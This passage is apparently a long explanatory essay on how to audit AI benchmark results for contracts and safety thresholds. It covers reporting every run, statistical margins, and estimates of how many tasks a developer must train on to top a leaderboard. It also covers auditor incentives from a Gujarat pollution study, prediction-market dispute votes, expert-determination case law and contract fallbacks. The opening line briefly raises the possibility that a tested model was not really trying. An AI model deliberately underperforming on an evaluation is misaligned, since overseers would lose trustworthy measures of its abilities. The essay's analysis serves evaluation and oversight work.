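If a model fails a task on all 300 attempts, its true success rate with that method could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation assumes the model was trying, which an auditor can't confirm from the score.

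### Did the developer report every run?

Before testing, a developer can register a plan that states how many runs it will make and which one counts. The auditor can then compare the plan with the log of runs and the computing bills. If one run takes 500 chip-hours and the developer used 2,000 on the test, a report of a single run leaves three runs unexplained. A developer could still hide extra runs by recording them as different work or renting computers under another name.

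The simplest defence is for the auditor to run the official test only once, on questions the developer has never received. ARC Prize's hidden final tasks work this way. Unreported practice runs may help a developer improve its model, but the developer can't choose among several final scores.

### Is the result clear of the threshold?

To judge how uncertain a score is, the auditor needs the result on each question, not just the total. Suppose a contract pays if a model's true score is at least 80%, and the test has 400 independent questions. The standard error is two points, so the model would have to score about 83.3% for the auditor to be 95% confident that its true score meets the threshold. If the questions instead come in 40 groups of ten, with each group based on the same text or program, mistakes tend to cluster. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard error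 rises to about 3.3 points and the required score to 85.5%.

For a safety threshold, the margin belongs on the other side. In both cases, it covers only random error, not bias.

### Estimating how easy a benchmark is to rig

Checking one result shows little about how hard it will be to cheat on the benchmark when more depends on it. Gordienko and colleagues offer a way to estimate this in advance for benchmarks that combine many tasks. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. They treat each task as a voter who ranks the AI models, and training a model on a task's questions as bribing that voter to rank it first. They then calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to top the leaderboard.

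The number of task scores that must be raised to change the ranking depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks. Suppose a benchmark averages scores on 20 tasks, and the leader has 80% while a challenger has 74%. The challenger is 120 points behind in total (6 × 20). If its three worst scores are 40%, 45% and 50%, raising the first two to 100% gains 115 points, which is 5 too few. Raising the third to 100% as well puts the challenger in first place.

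A different rule, mean win rate, gives a model credit on each task for the share of models it equals or beats. Suppose the challenger's 40% on its worst task already equals or beats 90% of the models. Raising that score to 100% would add 60 points to its total under the averaging rule, but only about 10 percentage points to its win rate on that task.

The researchers applied four rules to two benchmarks. They used the scores of 22 models on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They treated each model in turn as the one a developer wanted to promote. The table gives the median number of tasks that had to be rigged.

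| Rule | What puts a model first | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Highest average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | Highest median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | Equalling or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | Highest average share of models equalled or beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under mean win rate, it is NP-hard to find the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig, which means no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

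The medians understate the risk in a close contest because they include many weak models that would need a lot of help to win. On MMLU, two of the 21 models not already in first place could reach it with five subjects or fewer under the average rule, and none could under mean win rate. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models.

The study assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it without lowering other scores. Real leaks often raise scores less and can lower others, so a developer would usually need to rig more tasks than the study estimates. The study does not cover other ways of cheating, such as selective reporting or the choice of prompts. Adding or removing other models can also change the order of models ranked by mean win rate. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU scores, switched to average scores for a newer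 benchmark in 2025.

The number of tasks a challenger must rig to win can help set a limit on the stake. Suppose that obtaining and training on each task costs $10,000, and that rigging enough of them raises the challenger's chance of winning from 25% to 100%. If three tasks are enough and there is no penalty, cheating pays once the stake exceeds $40,000 ($30,000 / 0.75). If it takes nine tasks, the limit is $120,000. Cheating on more tasks is also easier to detect. If each rigged task has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the challenger gets caught 27% of the time with three tasks and 61% with nine. Before attaching a stake, the organiser could pay a team to train an open model on some of the questions, and use the measured rise in its score instead of assuming perfect scores.

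### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good records are of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore them. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution control in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do them. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while auditing a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

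The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, paid from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

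Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit (at 75% to 100% of it), but re-checks found only 19% there. A similar cluster of AI test results just on the convenient side of a threshold would deserve investigation, even if each audit looked sound.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

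About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

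Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing better work.

### Few auditors and confidential models

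AI evaluators have much the same conflict of interest, but money is only part of it. Even an evaluator that accepts no fee depends on the developer for access to the next model. A central pool would therefore have to come with guaranteed access, which probably requires a law. In Gujarat's experiment, the regulator approved the changes under study and took part in the research team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

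Random assignment is harder with few auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, while only a handful of organisations may be able to test the most advanced AI models. They could still be assigned by lot, but each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must invest a lot in understanding a client. They also say that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

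Re-checks could work better for AI than for pollution, because a stored model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Since there are few audits, a second body could repeat some of the tests within each one. If an audit has 20 tests and the second body repeats four at random, an auditor who falsified one result has a 20% chance of being caught, and one who falsified five has about a 72% chance. A government institute could do this work if developers had to give it the same access as the first auditor.

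### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

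The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by January 31, 2027. By that date, each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

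Each company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to decide which standards the auditor will check. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Not stated in the deadlines |
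| Re-checks of the auditor | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None in the deadlines |

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance complained of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm could gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results suggest Desai is right to ask. Anthropic's own policy goes further in one respect by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve external reviewers.

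The word "audit" can also cover very different amounts of checking. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The lowest level could reasonably be enough for awarding a small prize, but a decision to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon needs something much closer to the highest. The accord's published deadlines don't specify a level.

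### Security, cost and delay

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Someone could steal any additional copy of a model's weights. Auditors can avoid making one by working on the developer's premises and computers, as long as they choose the tests and keep their own log. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the most informative evidence may also be the most useful to competitors. Anthropic redacted much of what METR had seen for this reason. An auditor can read such evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusions and a description of what it left out. But the public then has to trust the auditor, so it matters even more who chose and paid for the audit.

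Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that Gujarat's new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. A large developer can probably afford the computing, because even ten tests as expensive as GPT-6 Astra's $26,000 run on ARC-AGI-3 would cost $260,000. Skilled people may be the greater constraint. Esposito and Zhang studied data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert work, and found a pay premium for work requiring expert judgement. Small developers could struggle to pay these rates, but a central pool could charge each company in proportion to its revenue.

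A month's delay can cost far more than the audit. Auditors can start much of the work, such as searching the training data and inspecting logging systems, before the model is finished, so only the final tests have to wait. A deadline for the auditor would also help, but it should run from the day the developer hands over complete records. Otherwise the developer could use up the auditor's time by delivering them late.

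## Settling disputes and providing fallbacks

An audit can show that a result is doubtful, but somebody still has to decide who gets paid. Kalshi decides disputes about its own contracts, while Polymarket leaves them to a vote by holders of a crypto token. Companies often agree in advance on an expert who will decide. A court or an arbitrator (a private judge the parties have agreed to obey) can hear most disputes, including challenges to how somebody else reached a decision.

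| Who decides | Usual time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract operator | Days | Can act at once | Interprets rules it wrote itself |
| Token holders | About a week | No single company has the last word | Voters may have bet on the result |
| Expert | Weeks or months | Understands the evidence | Mistakes are hard to appeal |
| Court or arbitrator | Months or years | Can order a party to hand over evidence | Costs too much for small claims |

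### Polymarket and the UMA vote

Polymarket settles many of its markets through UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750 for Polymarket questions. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. An objector has to post an equal bond. The first objection starts a new round of proposals, and a second sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. Whoever is wrong loses the bond, and half of it goes to the other side.

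Holders must stake (deposit) their tokens to vote. They vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins if it gets 65% of the staked tokens. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose some tokens to the majority. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never reach a vote. Many disputes are easy to resolve. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an answer too early.

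According to an older version of UMA's documentation, the vote is supposed to stay honest because buying enough tokens to control it must cost more than an attacker could win from all the contracts that depend on it. Token holders had to compare the two amounts by hand and raise fees if the margin became too small.

The price of the tokens overstates the cost of an attack, because the attacker still owns them after the vote. Suppose honest voters have staked 20 million tokens. An outsider would need another 37 million to hold 65% of the total. These would cost roughly $15 million at 40 cents each, the price listed by the financial news site Invezz in about June 2026, or more if the buying pushed up the price. UMA makes holders wait a week to withdraw their tokens and expects the price to fall sharply after a corrupt vote. If it fell by 40%, the attacker would lose $6 million. The attacker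 would avoid the penalties, which fall on voters in the minority, so the attack would pay whenever the false result was worth more than $6 million.

Liu and colleagues checked a similar condition on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, taking an attacker's possible gain to be the money that still depended on each outcome. They required the stake behind a 65% majority to be at least as large as that gain, so a market with $6.5 million at risk would need $10 million of staked tokens. In 24 markets, the voters' combined tokens were worth too little to meet this condition. These markets were under 1% of the disputes, but they were the ones where an attacker had the most to gain relative to the voters' stake.

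### The Ukraine minerals market

Traders on Polymarket traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The market settled as "Yes" on March 25, although no qualifying agreement existed. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relayed reports that one person had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*.

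If the large holder's 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, a 65% majority required about 13 million, so the holder needed 8 million more from other voters. Those voters had a reason to help even if they had no bet, because UMA pays voters for agreeing with the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how decentralised prediction markets work, explains that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they can see that large holders favour a false answer. UMA's ballot is secret, but Polymarket directs people to argue about the evidence in public chat channels before the vote, and a large holder can announce its view there.

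The episode is good evidence that the price of a majority is the wrong measure of what it costs to corrupt a vote, since someone with a quarter of the votes may be able to get the rest to vote the same way. It doesn't prove that corrupting this vote was profitable, because the reports don't establish how much the large holder had bet, or whether the voters were dishonest or merely read the question loosely.

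*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that in roughly one in five Polymarket disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to voting on markets in which he had positions. He said the only choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

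A system can address Scout's valid point about expertise by drawing voters at random from a qualified group. Kleros, another crypto-based system, picks jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stake. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system, notes that each appeal in Kleros doubles the jury and adds one juror. Someone with 25% of the stake would have about a 16% chance of controlling a jury of three, 7% for a jury of seven and under 2% for a jury of fifteen.

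Liu and colleagues would keep the token vote but let anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the tokens of people who had voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the losers, but couldn't reverse the payout. The researchers estimate that $120 in rewards would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets with sufficient stake, if checking an answer costs a voter $1 on average. A $1 cost is realistic when voters only have to read which model led a leaderboard at noon, but repeating a single benchmark test can cost thousands of dollars, so token holders are poorly placed to judge whether a score is right.

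### Kalshi, Polymarket and Cardi B

At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone during another singer's halftime show. Traders on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi had bet on whether she would perform. Polymarket settled on "Yes", although some users objected. Kalshi stopped trading and settled at the last price, paying 26 cents for each "Yes" contract and 74 cents for each "No". Trading on Kalshi's market for all the possible performers had exceeded $47.3 million, according to Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*.

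The law firm Steptoe reports that Kalshi's definition of performing excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. But nobody could tell whether Cardi B had sung, so Kalshi used a rule that gives it sole discretion when its terms don't resolve an ambiguity. Similarly, even if an AI contract defines a passing score exactly, nobody may be able to tell whether a model achieved it if the developer didn't keep the test transcripts. Steptoe advises exchanges to define their terms and specify in advance which evidence will be decisive.

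The last price is a reasonable estimate of what each contract was worth, and because 26 and 74 cents add up to a dollar, Kalshi kept none of the traders' money. But someone who had paid 10 cents for a "Yes" contract made 16 cents, while someone who had paid 60 cents lost 34. The rule also gives traders a reason to manipulate the price. A trader with 100,000 "Yes" contracts who saw the dispute coming and pushed up the price by ten cents before the halt would gain $10,000. An average price from the hour before the show would have been harder to move.

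An operator like Kalshi has an advantage over UMA's voters because it pays out the same total whoever wins. *SoK* explains that traders' own money fully backs the contracts. But dissatisfied traders have few ways to challenge the operator's decisions. When one "Yes" holder complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700, the agency stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

Suing over $3,700 would probably cost more than it could recover. Traders could share the cost by suing as a group, but Steptoe recommends that exchanges require individual arbitration and rule out class actions. Token votes can also be challenged in court. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit that July alleging that Polymarket's method of settling bets is open to manipulation.

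### When courts reopen an expert's decision

OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel resembled expert determination, in which the parties agree to be bound by a specialist's answer. An expert can investigate independently and doesn't have to hold a hearing, while an arbitrator acts much like a judge and usually decides legal claims too.

English courts rarely reopen an expert's decision just because it is wrong. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that the decision binds the parties unless the expert departed materially from instructions, for example by valuing the wrong company's shares. An expert who follows the instructions but makes a mistake has still done what the parties agreed to. Fraud also invalidates a decision, and many contracts add an exception for "manifest error", which the courts limit to errors so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree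 about them.

The most instructive English case for AI testing is *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001). A contract for the sale of gasoil named the method for measuring its density, but the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that the result wasn't binding because the parties hadn't agreed to that method. Similarly, if a contract names version 3 of a benchmark and the expert uses version 4 because it has fewer mistakes, the losing side probably wouldn't be bound by the result. It probably would be bound if the expert used version 3 but marked a few answers wrongly.

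Courts also decide how far an expert's authority extends, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Barclays Bank v Nylon Capital* (2011). Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, takes a similar approach. In *Penton v Informa* (2018), its Court of Chancery drew on English law and held that an expert, unlike an arbitrator, normally decides a specific factual question and leaves legal questions to the court. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this distinction in *Terrell v Kiromic* (2023).

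A Delaware expert appointed to decide a narrow question therefore can't reopen the whole deal. In *Chicago Bridge v Westinghouse* (2017), the buyer of a nuclear construction business asked an accountant to settle a price adjustment worth more than $2 billion. Much of its claim was that the seller's past accounts had never followed proper standards. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the accountant could consider only changes since those accounts, measured with the same accounting methods. An AI expert appointed to check a score would likewise have no power to decide that the parties had chosen a bad benchmark.

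An arbitrator's award is also hard to overturn. American courts can set one aside for reasons such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake. English law allows some appeals on points of law unless the parties exclude them.

### Breaching a contract by preventing a trigger

A party that must pay when a threshold is crossed can also stop the other side from crossing it. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in 2019. It promised the sellers up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones, mainly approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration. The robots reached none of them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

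The sellers sued through a representative, Fortis Advisors. J&J had promised to work as hard towards the milestones as it usually did on its "priority" medical devices. In 2024, the Court of Chancery found that J&J had instead made Auris's main robot compete with one of J&J's own and then combined the two projects. The court held that J&J had broken the contract and committed fraud, and awarded the sellers over $1 billion.

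J&J appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). It upheld the findings that J&J couldn't give the milestones a lower priority whenever other business concerns made that convenient, and that J&J's chief executive had made a false statement that helped persuade Auris to accept a conditional payment. But it reversed the ruling on the first milestone. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues attribute $300 million of the original award to that milestone in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

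The reversed part of the ruling is also relevant to AI contracts. The contract tied the first milestone to a specific FDA procedure, in which a company shows that its device is much like an existing one. The FDA stopped accepting that procedure for the robot's first use in general surgery. The Court of Chancery held that J&J then had an implied duty to try a more demanding procedure. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a rule for it. If a contract names a benchmark that later closes, a court could likewise find no implied duty to use another test, since it is well known in AI that benchmarks become outdated.

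The sellers won mainly because J&J had made an express promise of effort. A contract that ties payment to a benchmark score needs a similar promise if one side controls the computing power, the data or the decision to submit a model. It should also set out what happens if a party breaks that promise. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury* (2025), ship buyers failed to supply the documents needed to open an account for their deposits, and the UK Supreme Court refused to treat the deposits as due. The sellers could claim damages for the breach, but they would have to prove their loss.

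### Choosing a fallback

Sometimes a test cannot produce a usable result because a website has closed, a model is unavailable or the questions have leaked. The contract or law then needs a fallback, but each of the main options gives somebody a reason to want the test to fail.

| Fallback | Where it works well | Who may gain if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a result | Short interruptions | Whoever holds the money or avoids the duty meanwhile |
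| Use a second source | Two tests that give similar results | Whoever does better on the second |
| Carry forward the last valid result | Abilities that change slowly | Whoever the old result favours |
| Split the payment | Failures that are nobody's fault | Whoever expected to get less than the split |
| Void the contract and return the money | Simple bets | Whoever expected to lose |
| Presume the threshold crossed | Dangers where a missed trigger is very costly | Whoever is due to be paid, if the trigger is a payment |

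If a contract allows waiting for a late result, it needs a time limit. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) examined new software that connects Polymarket to UMA and found that it could leave a market unresolved indefinitely. If a contract switches to a second source whose scores run higher or lower than the original's, the new scores need an adjustment, just as SOFR needed one when it replaced LIBOR. Carrying forward an old result suits a short gap, but the best score on an AI benchmark can be badly out of date within months.

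The default should depend on which error costs more. Suppose *p* is the probability that the true value is above the threshold, *F* is the cost of a false trigger and *M* the cost of a missed one. Treating the threshold as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and treating it as not crossed has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. It is therefore better to presume it crossed when

*p* > F / (F + M)

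If needless safeguards would cost $20 million and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $380 million of damage on average, it makes sense to presume the model is dangerous whenever the probability that it is exceeds 5%. For a bonus between two companies, a wrong payment costs one side what it gives the other, so wrongly paying and wrongly withholding are about equally bad, and the cutoff is near 50%. The EU's compute threshold works like the safety example, since a model above it has the extra duties until its provider proves an exception.

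The second consideration is who could have caused the test to break down. Suppose a customer owes a developer $1 million if a model passes a test, and both think it has a 30% chance of passing. The developer then expects $300,000 on average. If the contract splits the money when the test breaks down, the developer gets $500,000, which is $200,000 more than it expected. If a breakdown voids the contract, the customer saves the $300,000 it expected to pay. Only a fallback payment of $300,000 would leave both indifferent. Kalshi's use of the last price comes close to this, but most contracts have no market price to use.

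A party that gains when a test has no result will try to prevent one, and it can often do so without obvious misconduct, for instance by delivering records late or disputing every choice of evaluator. The fallback should therefore go against whoever controlled the step that failed, unless that party shows it wasn't to blame. For example, a developer that doesn't provide its model gets no payment, and a customer that doesn't provide the test documents pays in full. A neutral rule, such as splitting the money, is needed only for failures outside both sides' control.

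For safety thresholds, this reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the comparison of costs. The developer usually controls access to the model and benefits if no test takes place. Presuming that the threshold has been crossed when there is no test removes the developer's reason to obstruct testing. The presumption could still be unfair if a regulator or an outside evaluator caused the delay. Giving the evaluator a deadline, and requiring only less expensive safeguards until then, would reduce that problem.

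### An illustrative contract

The following example contract and its benchmark, ClaimTest, are invented. An insurer pays an AI developer a bonus of up to $400,000 a year for a model that assesses claims. An independent laboratory tests the model every June from 2027 to 2029. The figures would need adjusting for any real contract.

| Term | What the parties agree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model in use on June 1, identified by the hash of its weights and a list of its settings and tools | The developer can't submit a better model than the insurer uses |
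| Test version | ClaimTest 3, with 1,000 new questions, one attempt each and a fixed computing budget | An expert who uses another method may produce a result that isn't binding |
| Error margin | The bonus rises evenly from nothing at 78% to $400,000 at 82% | A few lucky answers can't decide the whole bonus |
| Provisional result | The laboratory sends both sides the score within 10 days, and the insurer pays whatever isn't in dispute | A small objection can't hold up the whole payment |
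| Challenge period | 15 working days, and each objection must name the questions or the step at fault | Checking a test takes longer than the two hours Polymarket allows, but nobody can delay forever |
| Evidence | Both sides get the transcripts, marking notes and a log of every run; a party that withholds a record can't benefit from its absence | The side that holds the records has no reason to lose them |
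| Decider | A named expert, with a named substitute, decides whether the laboratory followed the test rules and marked the answers correctly; a court decides what the contract means | The expert handles only questions that need technical knowledge |
| Correction after payment | For 12 months, either side can reclaim money if the wrong model was tested, questions leaked or someone cheated | Fraud doesn't become profitable once the money has moved, but payments do become final |
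| Retirement | If three other developers' models score above 95%, a new version replaces the test from the following year | The insurer doesn't keep paying extra for what any supplier offers, and nobody can change the test after seeing a score |
| End date | The last test is in June 2029, and no claim can start after June 2031 | Neither side depends for long on a test that may lose its meaning |

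If the true score is 80%, the measured score on a test of 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size changes the bonus by roughly $130,000. If the bonus instead depended on a single threshold at 80%, the same error could change it by the full $400,000.

To replace ClaimTest 3, the laboratory would run the old and new versions on the same five older models and find the scores on the new version that correspond to 78% and 82% on the old one. If the results were unclear, the named expert would choose the new range before anyone tested the developer's current model.

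The contract also needs a fallback in case the test can't be run. If the developer prevents the test, it gets no bonus that year, but the insurer pays $400,000 if the insurer prevents it. If neither is to blame, the laboratory has 60 days to try again, and if that fails, the insurer pays half that amount. The half payment still gives a developer that expects a low score a reason to block the test, so each side has to show that a failure in something it controlled wasn't its fault.

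Suppose the model scores 81%, which earns the developer a $300,000 bonus, and the insurer objects to the marking of 12 answers. If all 12 objections succeeded, the score would be 79.8% and the bonus $180,000. The insurer pays the $180,000 at once and puts the other $120,000 in an account that neither side controls. The expert agrees with the insurer on five answers, which makes the score 80.5% and the bonus $250,000. The developer receives $70,000 from the account and the insurer gets back $50,000. They split the expert's fee according to how many objections each side lost, so if the fee is $24,000, the insurer pays $14,000 for losing seven and the developer pays $10,000 for losing five. This gives the insurer a reason to leave out weak objections and the developer a reason to concede strong ones.
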